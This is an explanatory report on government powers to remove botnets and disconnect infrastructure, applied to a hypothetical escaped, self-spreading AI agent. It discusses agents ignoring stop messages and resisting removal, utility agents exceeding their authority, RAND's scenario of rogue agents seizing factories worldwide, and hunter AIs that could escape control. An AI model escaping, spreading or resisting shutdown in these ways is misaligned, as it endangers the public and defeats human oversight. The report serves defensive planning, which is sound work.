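Governments carried out at least three large operations against malicious networks in the second half of 2026. In July, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a network that routed traffic through other people's devices. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links NetNut to infections with several versions of Mirai, a program that takes over devices such as cameras and routers.

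In September, authorities and security experts dismantled Sality, a Russia-based botnet that had lasted 23 years. Sality had no central server to seize, because infected computers passed instructions to one another. In *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, Kapko (2026) attributes its long survival to this design.

On November 12 the Justice Department announced that it had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that officials blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. The department also seized domain names used in the attacks.

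These were operations against conventional criminal networks. No government has publicly announced that it removed a self-directed AI agent from private computers.

### Would the same methods work on an AI agent?

The successful removals had four things in common. Investigators knew how the program received its orders, the code was the same or nearly the same on every machine, they could test a removal command in advance, and enough of the machines were within a court's jurisdiction. An AI agent could make each of these conditions harder to meet.

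An agent that carries its own model doesn't need instructions from a server, so there may be no server to seize. But agents that work together still have to communicate, as OpenAI's did through their message board. Investigators who found such a channel could use it to locate the copies, much as the FBI made infected routers reveal which other devices they were communicating with.

Investigators could also post messages telling the agents to stop, since agents act on text they read. This is worth trying, but it is much less dependable than PlugX's self-delete command, because an agent can ignore a message it finds suspicious and might then distrust anything else posted in the same place.

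**Fixed code.** The FBI could give the Exchange servers exact instructions because it knew the path of each web shell. An AI agent's programs and file names can differ from machine to machine, but its weights are harder to disguise. If someone stole the weights from a developer, the developer can compare them with the original. A simple fingerprint of the file would fail if the agent changed even one number, but comparing many of the numbers would still show the resemblance.

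But to make that comparison, investigators would have to search the files on someone's computer. The warrants for Exchange, KV and PlugX ruled out taking anything except the malicious software and some technical information. A search for an AI model would need broader permission, and it would miss machines that hold only a small program and send requests to a model running elsewhere.

If a removal command makes a fixed program delete itself correctly on one router, it will probably work on other routers of the same type. An AI agent may respond differently each time, so a successful test on one machine is weaker evidence that the command will work on the next.

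Suppose investigators test a removal method on 100 copies of an agent and it works every time. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be about 3%, because a method with that failure rate passes 100 tests in a row about 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The American PlugX operation involved 4,258 machines. A 3% failure rate on that many would leave about 128 working copies. If each copy spread to 0.33 new machines per hour, the rate estimated earlier, and there were enough new targets, the total would be back to 4,258 in about 11 hours. Investigators would therefore have to close the agent's way in when they removed it. The FBI didn't do that on the Exchange servers, and on the KV routers its block lasted only until the next restart.

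The agent may also resist. Volt Typhoon took about two days to start its main counterattack. Another group of Chinese state hackers tried and failed to stop a 2024 FBI operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. An AI agent that noticed copies disappearing could react within minutes, at any hour, on every remaining machine.

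In these operations, an American judge's warrant covered only computers in the United States. That was good enough against spies, because each cleaned computer was one fewer for them to use. Such a warrant is less useful against software that spreads by itself, because copies in other countries can reinfect the cleaned computers. PlugX reached more than 170 countries, and only ten besides the United States removed it.

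Copies of an AI model on rented servers would be easier to shut down, because a cloud company can suspend a customer's machine under their contract, without a warrant.

Removal is also slow. The fastest of the five operations came 38 days after the public warning, while the AI model in the earlier estimate would spread from 1% to 90% of its targets in about 20 hours. Finding the machines, getting control of a server and testing the command probably cause more of the delay than the courts do, since an FBI agent can swear to the facts by telephone, as one did in the PlugX case. Governments could do some of this technical work beforehand by practising removals on copies of the leading open-weight models.

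### The worm that repaired computers

If an AI agent spreads faster than people can remove it, a government might consider releasing a program that searches for infected computers and repairs them. Someone released a program of this kind in 2003.

That August, the Blaster worm was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month before. A week after it appeared, an unknown person released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It was also programmed to delete itself in 2004.

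Welchia still did a lot of harm. Each copy sent out many short messages to find other computers, and the combined traffic swamped networks. Welchia disrupted check-in at Air Canada, slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and infected cash machines at two banks. In September it put the State Department's system for checking visa applicants out of action for several hours.

A government could write a better program than Welchia by limiting how fast it searched for other computers, testing it on common systems and keeping it away from hospitals. But a worm's author can't easily recall it after discovering a mistake, and nobody can test it on every machine it will reach. An unexpected restart that is only a nuisance on an office computer can be dangerous on one that controls a pump.

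Sending repairs from a central server is much safer than releasing a repair that copies itself from machine to machine. Investigators could search for infected machines from their own servers, send each one a repair, and stop if something went wrong on the first hundred. The FBI's operations on Exchange servers and against the KV botnet worked roughly like this.

The law would still limit such a repair service. The botnet provision in Rule 41 applies to computers that someone has already damaged, so it wouldn't let the FBI patch vulnerable computers that the agent hadn't reached yet. Those are the computers that most need protection during a fast outbreak. Unless Congress changed the law, the government would have to rely on owners, internet providers and software companies to patch them. Microsoft and Apple are better placed than the FBI to do this because they can already send updates to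 hundreds of millions of computers whose owners have agreed to receive them.

Replacing Welchia's fixed code with an AI model would make the repair program more adaptable, but it would also put a second self-copying AI system on other people's computers.

### Privacy and safety objections

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2016), a digital rights group, opposed the change to Rule 41. It argued that one warrant for unidentified computers across the country fails to describe the place to be searched, which the Fourth Amendment requires, and exposes many innocent people to a search. It also objected that American investigators could end up searching computers abroad without using the treaties that let countries request evidence from each other.

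The Justice Department replied in *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* that the change only determines which judge may consider a warrant application. Judges still have to apply the Fourth Amendment, and the law already let investigators search an innocent crime victim's property. The department promised careful testing to reduce the risk of breaking computers, and argued that officials must weigh that risk against the damage criminals are already doing.

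The operations since then mostly support the department's position. The FBI used only narrow commands, says it took no personal files, and worked with the French police on PlugX instead of cleaning foreign computers on its own. None of the five operations is known to have caused serious damage.

The objections are stronger for an AI agent. Investigators would need to look at more of each computer, and they would have less time to test. They might also have to install their own software. In the KV case, the FBI told the judge it wasn't asking to do that.

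Owners also have little say. They usually can't object beforehand, because the FBI asks for secrecy so that the attackers won't be warned. Afterwards, many rely on an email from their internet provider to find out, which they may miss or take for a scam. In 2011 the government asked for written consent before uninstalling anything, but by 2021 it no longer did. Secrecy makes sense when hackers could learn about the removal from the news. But if an AI agent had already noticed it, there would be little reason to keep it from the owners, who could help by disconnecting their machines.

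An outside review after each operation would be a sensible safeguard, because the public now mostly has to rely on the FBI's own statements that its commands did no harm.

### Japan's broader powers

Japan's parliament went further in May 2025 by passing an "active cyber defence" law. The law lets specially designated police officers enter a computer being used for a serious attack and disable the harmful program, or order the computer's administrator to do it. The armed forces can take part in the most serious cases. These powers were due to take effect by late November 2026.

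| | United States, Rule 41 | Japan, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A judge | An independent commission, or the commission afterwards if the case is urgent |
| When officials can act | After someone has damaged computers | When leaving the attack alone could cause serious harm |
| Machines abroad | The FBI has left them to other countries in the operations above | Police and armed forces can act, after consulting the foreign minister |
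| Main target | Infected computers | Computers that attackers are using, including hijacked ones |

Japan's law is better suited to stopping a fast attack because officials can act first and report to the commission later, and they don't have to wait for damage in five districts. They can also act against a server abroad if its host country is slow to help, although that country may regard this as an attack on its territory.

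The law also lets the Japanese government collect some internet traffic data to find attackers. It excludes traffic that stays within Japan and limits analysis to technical details such as addresses, to protect the constitutional right to private communication. The monitoring could therefore miss an AI agent moving between two Japanese data centres.

The military power has a limit much like the one in American law. It covers only highly organised and planned attacks by people outside Japan, so it might not cover an AI system that had escaped from a company in Tokyo. The police could still act, but they would face the same technical problem as the FBI, because they could have permission to enter a computer and still have no command that an AI agent will follow.

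## Disconnecting pipelines, power grids and government networks

When nobody can remove an attacker from a network, the owner of a threatened service can still disconnect it. Criminals and self-copying AI systems can't reach a pump with no outside connection unless they are already inside. But customers lose whatever depended on the connection, and restarting a service can take much longer than stopping it.

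### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel through 5,500 miles of pipe from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted the company's files and wanted money for the key. The employee told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive told senators that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that the whole pipeline was closed.

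No government was involved in that decision. Any Colonial employee can stop the line if they think it is unsafe, and one supervisor had the authority, means and willingness to act within about an hour of hearing about the problem.

As far as investigators could tell a month later, the attack had reached only the office systems. The pipeline's control equipment was on a separate network, but on May 7 Colonial didn't know whether the hackers had got into that network too. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount said that even a "one percent chance" of this justified shutting down the pipeline.

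Colonial began returning its lines to service on the evening of May 12, about five and a half days later. At its usual 100 million gallons a day, it would have carried roughly 550 million gallons in that time. People panic-bought fuel, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out, according to Senator Josh Hawley. Colonial also paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin, although the Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoins.

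Staff got some local lines running by hand within hours. They considered running the whole system that way, but decided it would be quicker to repair the office systems that the pipeline needed. Separating the two networks was less useful than it sounds, because the pipeline couldn't run normally without the office systems. Blount added that many of the people who used to operate pipelines by hand have retired.

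Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as airports, offered Colonial a voluntary security review. Colonial put it off, which Blount blamed on Covid and an office move. After the attack, TSA issued two binding directives, which the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) summarises. The first, on May 26, required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, keep a security coordinator available at all times, and look for gaps in their defences. The second, on July 19, required them to adopt specific protections, plan how to limit disruption during an attack, and get a yearly outside review of their network design.

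TSA has renewed and extended both sets of requirements, according to a later Federal Register notice. None of the published requirements specifies when an operator must shut down.

### Orders to disconnect federal networks

CISA can order a disconnection, but only on civilian federal networks. It did so in December 2020 after hackers hid a back door in Orion, a program made by SolarWinds that many agencies used to manage their networks. On Sunday, December 13, CISA's *ED 21-01* required agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions immediately and report back by noon on Monday. It was only the fifth emergency directive CISA had issued, according to Defense One (2020).

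Despite the tight deadline, the hackers had already had months to use the affected versions, which SolarWinds had released between March and June. CISA also had evidence that the same hackers had got in by routes that didn't involve Orion. The US government publicly attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service the following April.

Disconnecting Orion also meant that agencies had to search for intruders without one of the tools they used to monitor traffic on their networks. In January, CISA set conditions for using Orion again, with the strictest rules for networks where the hackers had gone beyond the first back door.

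The order didn't apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems. Private companies could follow it voluntarily (SC Media, *Disconnect or power down*), but CISA couldn't make them.

In January 2024 CISA gave a similar order about two Ivanti products that control remote access to networks. It first told agencies on January 19 to apply temporary protections, but attackers found ways around them. On January 31, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. on February 2 to disconnect all of these products. Before reconnecting one, an agency had to wipe it, rebuild it with newer software, and replace the passwords, keys and certificates it might have exposed. The order had the same limits as the one on SolarWinds.

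Organisations don't always carry out orders correctly. In September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* told agencies to disconnect certain old Cisco firewalls by September 30, but let agencies that couldn't install an update instead. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* later reported that several organisations thought they had installed the right updates when they hadn't. In April 2026, Cisco disclosed that hackers could stay on some devices even after owners installed the September patches, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *AL25-012*. Unplugging an infected firewall would have cut the hackers off in either case.

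### Who can give orders in the United States

Federal powers over networks are spread across several laws, each written for a different kind of emergency:

| Power | Who uses it | Who has to obey | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | CISA | Civilian federal agencies | No power over private companies or the military |
| Pipeline security directive | TSA | Owners and operators of critical pipelines | Ends after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it |
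| Grid emergency order | Energy Secretary | Owners, users and operators of the main power grid | The president must first identify an emergency in writing, and each order lasts up to 15 days |
| Wartime control of communications | President | Telephone and other wired networks | Requires a state or threat of war |

CISA can order an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a system that handles the agency's information, including one that a contractor runs for it. This probably lets CISA tell every civilian agency to stop using a particular AI model, but the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

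Congress created the grid power in 2015, in section 215A of the Federal Power Act. The Energy Secretary can use it when a malicious electronic act has disrupted the equipment that keeps the grid reliable, or when there is imminent danger that one will. An order needs no hearing or advance notice, so the Secretary could quickly tell power companies to disconnect AI agents from their control systems. However, the law covers the high-voltage grid and leaves out most local distribution, except where it serves critical defence sites. It is also uncertain whether damage by agents that had escaped from a test would count as a malicious act. The computer-damage law behind Rule 41 raises much the same doubt.

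Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is much broader. The president can close any facility for wired communication, or put it under government control, once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. For radio, which would include mobile networks, any proclaimed national emergency is enough. Congress added the power over wires in 1942, with telephones and telegraphs in mind. A president could try to use it on internet providers, but an escaped American AI system would be a strange basis for proclaiming a threat of war. The law also contains no guidance on how to block an attack while keeping hospitals connected.

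Under these laws, a private water company or hospital would usually decide for itself whether to disconnect, because none of the four powers is designed to let an official order it to.

### The "internet kill switch" bill

Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper tried to fill this gap in June 2010 with the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency, during which a new office in the Department of Homeland Security could give orders to the companies that run the most critical infrastructure. The orders had to be the least disruptive feasible. Each emergency would have lasted 30 days unless the president renewed it, and the committee added a requirement that Congress approve any extension beyond 120 days.

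Opponents called it an internet kill switch. The name stuck because Lieberman told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. About two dozen civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that the emergency powers were vague enough to let officials cut off lawful speech. Technology companies feared that officials who didn't understand their networks would order something harmful.

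The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a cruder and wider power, and that their bill would provide a more precise one. This was a good argument, but it became harder to make after the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet in January 2011 to weaken mass protests. When the senators brought the bill back the next month, they added a clause saying that nobody in the government could use it to shut down the internet. The full Senate still never voted on it. Oddly, the objections stopped a power with time limits and left the 1934 law in place.

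Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act avoids part of this problem, since an order under it would go to the company running the model and wouldn't affect the network. But the bill wouldn't let the government disconnect a water company that was under attack.

### Australia's power to step in

Australia went further in 2021. Under the amended Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information from an operator during a serious cyber attack, or to direct it to take specific actions. As a last resort, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to intervene. Its staff can then examine the operator's computers, change or remove software, and disconnect machines.

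This is allowed only if the attack is likely to seriously harm Australia's stability, defence or security, no other law offers a practical response, and the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the attack itself. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the directorate can't use it to strike back at the attacker's computers.

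Microsoft objected that outsiders who arrive in the middle of an attack know less about a company's systems than its own staff and could make things worse. This is a serious risk at a power station, where disconnecting the wrong computer could cause the blackout responders were trying to prevent. The power to intervene makes more sense when an operator has run out of skilled staff or refuses to act.

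It would have changed little at Colonial, which shut down without prompting and then asked for help. It would also be hard to use in a campaign against hundreds of companies at once, because one agency has a limited number of experts to send.

### The attacks of late 2026

Campaigns on that scale have begun. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that since at least October attackers had used AI against several infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies, but it gave no total and didn't say how many were successful break-ins.

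Much of the FBI's warning is about ARTEX, a free security-testing program that attackers began using within weeks of its release in July. It lets users run AI agents against many targets at once. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. CISA says the attackers are using the usual methods, but faster and against more organisations.

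ARTEX also shows that taking a program down can do little once people have copied it. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of data collected between June 1 and November 24 found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after October 8. Some belong to researchers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

Attacks can move faster than official orders to disconnect. In October, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in attacks through ConnectWise, a software supplier. In several cases, the group gained high-level access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. CISA gave agencies until the next day to report that they had disconnected Orion, and two days to disconnect Ivanti's products. An operator's own staff can act faster, but the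 hackers who attacked Colonial copied almost 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, before anyone saw the ransom note.

The FBI therefore wants organisations to contain AI-run attacks automatically, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Automatic containment is sensible for a single account or computer, where a false alarm is only a nuisance. It would be reckless to let the same software close a pipeline, because attackers could then cause a fuel shortage just by setting off the alarm.

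Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that hackers targeted the control systems that run physical equipment at water companies in the summer of 2026. Government auditors have found that federal agencies haven't taken the required steps to protect their own control systems, and a coalition wants CISA to issue a binding order about it. In June, CISA's acting chief called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, describes a shift in American policy from preventing attacks towards keeping services running during them.

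### When the service runs on AI too

Planning to keep services running is getting harder because more of them depend on AI models. On September 29, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the government was working with infrastructure operators to deploy models "as quickly as possible" to secure their systems. He also told chief executives to find out which AI agents run on their systems and in their supply chains, and what those agents may access (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

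AI also helps run the equipment. Cilluffo and Sellers write that many American utilities use AI tools and other predictive software to warn staff early about faults. They are more worried about agents that can change settings or take equipment offline, since these could fail, exceed their authority or fall under an attacker's control. They want operators to be able to keep essential services running when an AI system has to be disconnected.

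A shutdown can do more harm once essential services rely on the model. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 in June, the model had been out for three days, so few essential services could have relied on it. A model that has been on sale for a year might be used to monitor alarms at a hundred power companies. Turning it off could stop an attack but also remove the tool those companies use to detect attacks, much as the Orion order did.

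Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the US government to recognise this dependence by making AI the country's 17th official critical infrastructure sector. Its proposal covers model weights, data centres and chips, and would put CISA in charge of security. The group argues that so many services share a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give AI companies priority for federal help, including threat intelligence and incident response, often for free.

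Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the most advanced models to get this status one day, perhaps as part of an existing sector such as information technology. But he expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI under Trump.

A designation might show officials which hospitals and utilities rely on which model, which they would need to know before turning one off. But developers could also use the designation to argue that their models are too important to turn off at all. To address this, Congress could make the designation also require companies that sell models to essential services to offer them a tested fallback.

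### A utility's choice

Suppose a power company has 60 substations and uses an agent, running on a hosted model, to adjust voltages and reroute power around faults. One winter afternoon, the company hears that agents on the same model have made unauthorised changes at two other utilities. The model's developer expects to need three days to find the cause. The company can stay connected, switch its agent to an older model, or run the substations by hand.

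The first problem with operating a power grid manually is staff. If a company has 60 substations and one crew can look after four, it needs 15 crews per shift, or 45 for three shifts a day. With only 20 crews, it can cover about 27 substations around the clock. It would have to send people where a failure would do the most harm and accept some power cuts elsewhere.

The next step is to compare costs. Here are some invented figures for the three days:

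- If the agent is dangerous and stays connected, it causes a blackout that costs $400 million.
- The older model costs $1 million in mistakes and slower repairs, and removes 80% of the danger.
- Manual operation costs $6 million in overtime and small power cuts, and removes all of the danger.

Let *p* be the chance that the company's own agent is dangerous. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

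stay connected = 400p

older model = 1 + 0.2 × 400p = 1 + 80p

manual operation = 6

| Chance that the agent is dangerous | Stay connected | Older model | Manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.4 million | $1.1 million | $6 million |
| 1% | $4 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $9 million | $6 million |

With these figures, the cheapest choice is to stay connected if the chance is below about 0.3%, switch to the older model if it is between about 0.3% and 6%, and operate manually if it is higher. At Blount's 1%, this company should therefore switch models and keep the power on, an option that Colonial didn't have.

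The result depends heavily on how much the older model differs from the newer one. If they share most of the same weaknesses and switching removes only 20% of the danger, switching is the cheapest choice only when *p* is between about 1.3% and 1.6%. Switching also wouldn't help if the problem was a stolen password that works with either model. A company that hasn't tested its fallback can't know which of these cases it is in.

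As a compromise, the company could let the agent keep reading the sensors but take away its ability to change anything. People would then check each recommendation and carry it out themselves. This needs more staff than normal operation but fewer than if people also did all the monitoring. Tired operators might, however, start approving everything the agent suggests.

If the government orders a shutdown, or the developer decides on one, the company can't stay connected and may have very little time. Anthropic's shutdown in June took only hours and came in the evening, when a utility in winter would be handling peak demand. An older model from the same developer might go offline too.

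An open-weight model running on the company's own computers, like the one Hugging Face fell back on in July, would keep running through both kinds of shutdown. But if that model turned out to be dangerous, the company itself would have to notice and turn it off.

The company should practise using whichever fallback it chooses. It could turn the agent off for one shift on a mild spring day, when demand is low and a mistake is less likely to leave people without heat, to see how many substations its crews can run.

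## An AI system that has already spread worldwide

A power company can turn off its own AI agent, but it can do little about copies running on thousands of other companies' computers. Nobody knows of an AI system that has spread that far. RAND, an American think tank, has studied how the US government might respond if one did.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

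In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acted on their own. The agents have spread through computers around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

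In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places like the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before it spreads further | Close cooperation within days |

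The United States can't easily send forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for help with American networks, so the players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed a week to trace an attack, even though they could compare each other's records.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could get them all switched off. They also had no list of infrastructure to unplug. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to act on because it names whole sectors, such as energy.

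In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet networks that people would need to organise a response. All four groups wanted backup systems for essential services and a back channel to China that existed before the crisis. Players in two runs disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy infected machines, since people might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

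### How far to trust the exercise

RAND designed this exercise to reveal what is missing, such as a list of equipment to disconnect, and exercises like it do this well.

The RAND exercise is much weaker evidence about what a president would do. The players gave advice for two hours and didn't face the consequences. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND chose many of the officials because they or their agencies worked on AI, so they may have taken the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than an average cabinet would. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and it wants many more runs before judging which policies are best.

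The second turn was also unrealistically clear because players received confirmation that AI agents had acted alone. Real officials would probably get a report full of doubts, and some would still suspect China. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, but that is partly because RAND wrote the scenario with the agents already everywhere.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways a government could respond at that stage: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one. Michael Vermeer, who also helped write the report on the exercise, told Vox that when people discuss such scenarios, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He chose these three because the United States could conceivably use them alone, quickly and with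 worldwide effect. He assumed that the AI threatened a catastrophe, because nothing less would justify the damage these options would cause.

### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a very short, intense burst of electromagnetic energy. Wires and antennas pick this up as a surge of voltage, which can destroy the components attached to them. The strongest fields reach about 50,000 volts per metre, so an antenna one centimetre long would receive:

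50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

That could be enough to ruin small electronic parts. However, a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and the same antenna inside one would pick up 50 volts. Large data centres are often built somewhat like this, so the computers a rogue AI most needs could be among the best protected. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, which makes the power grid more vulnerable than a server in a rack.

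Vermeer also estimates that the field from each explosion would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of roughly 180 kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would need pauses between them because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse. Nobody knows how long the pauses would have to be.

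Nobody can find out how well this would work without trying it. In 1962 an American nuclear test high above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but we can't infer much from that about how a similar explosion would affect a modern data centre.

A long power cut would do enormous harm to people. It would stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries, and disable the computers and telephones that people needed to fight the AI. A data centre with its own generators might keep running. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding above their territory and could reasonably conclude that a nuclear war had begun.

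Vermeer doubts that bombardment is a viable option, and he is surely right. If responders know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the electricity to those buildings instead. Otherwise, they would have to bombard whole continents without knowing whether that would stop it.

### A global internet shutdown

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

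The first uses *routing*. The internet is made up of many separately run networks, which announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

Another way is to attack the *domain name system*, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Thirteen root servers are at the top of this system, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. If they all stopped, other servers would gradually become unable to look up names.

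Governments could also cut *physical links*, especially undersea cables and the exchange points where networks connect to each other.

| Target | Who would have to cooperate | How the AI could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably based outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller networks it controls |
| Domain names | 12 organisations, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Use numerical addresses directly |
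| Physical links | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private cables and connections within a country |

Domain names would be the easiest target for the US government, but attacking them would probably achieve the least. Many servers keep copies of domain name records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would lose most of the web, but an AI that had saved a list of numerical addresses might carry on as before.

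A possible shortcut for routing is to cancel the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check each other's announcements. The system depends on five regional registries, and someone who controlled their keys could cancel the certificates of the largest networks. But few networks use the full version. In a 2022 survey of organisations interested in routing security, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version.

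Cutting physical links would be the most robust approach but also the slowest. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks responders could disrupt most traffic by disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables. The remaining traffic would have to share much slower connections.

Slower connections could seriously delay an AI that carries its own model. At 1 megabit per second, the larger model in the Palisade experiments would take about 11 days to send. Agents could still exchange short messages instantly and copy the model between machines in the same building at full speed. Slower connections would therefore limit the spread to new places far more than they would limit cooperation among existing copies.

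Shutting down the internet also doesn't remove any copies of the AI. People would have to clean the infected machines while the internet was off, or the AI would start spreading again once the connection returned. Even the fastest of the court-ordered clean-ups began 38 days after the public warning. Losing the internet for that long would be a catastrophe, because payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment depend on it. Responders would also have trouble sharing what they learned, as universities did during the Morris worm.

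### Sending AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release other programs against the AI. *Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. *Hunter/killer AI* would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Both programs would need to be as good at breaking into computers as the rogue AI. Vermeer assumes defenders could manage this, since someone would already have built an AI that can. But the rogue AI might have fixed the security flaws on the machines it controlled, which would lock the new programs out.

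Digital vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could delete them. They would take computing power from the machines' owners, and a hospital could lose a records system to them that had survived the rogue AI. The vermin's designers could build in an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it first.

The hard choice with a hunter is how much freedom to give it. A hunter that must wait for human approval might lose to an opponent that doesn't, but one without such limits could become a second AI that nobody controls. Even the Welchia worm, whose code was fixed and simple, did serious harm.

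Defenders would have a big advantage in computing power. The rogue AI would have to run on whatever machines it could steal and hold, while the hunter could use entire data centres with their owners' permission. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits people put on the hunter.

He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. I agree, mainly because people could test a hunter on a few networks with their owners' consent, and stop if it did harm. A nuclear explosion in space can't be tested as cautiously.

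Vermeer also suggests using the options in layers, starting with AI tools, then limiting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the later options could disable the AI tools. A hunter AI needs the network to reach infected machines, so a shutdown would cut it off from them, and a pulse could destroy the computers it runs on.

It might still be possible to stop a rogue AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. Today's models need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and people control the buildings that supply both. Data centre owners in many countries could together shut down a large share of the copies without breaking into anything, but they would have to know what to look for and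 trust whoever asked for the shutdown.

### What governments have prepared

Vermeer concludes that prevention and advance planning matter more because the last-resort options are so poor. Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, had already published recommendations for loss-of-control emergencies in July 2025. The next table compares some of these recommendations with what governments and companies had done by early December 2026, though not necessarily in response to the study.

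| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Agree on a definition of loss of control and on ways to detect it | Partial. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, but there is no shared international definition |
| Develop standard tests for warning signs | Little. OpenAI's tests and the AI Security Institute's ranked the same two models in opposite orders for unauthorised attacks |
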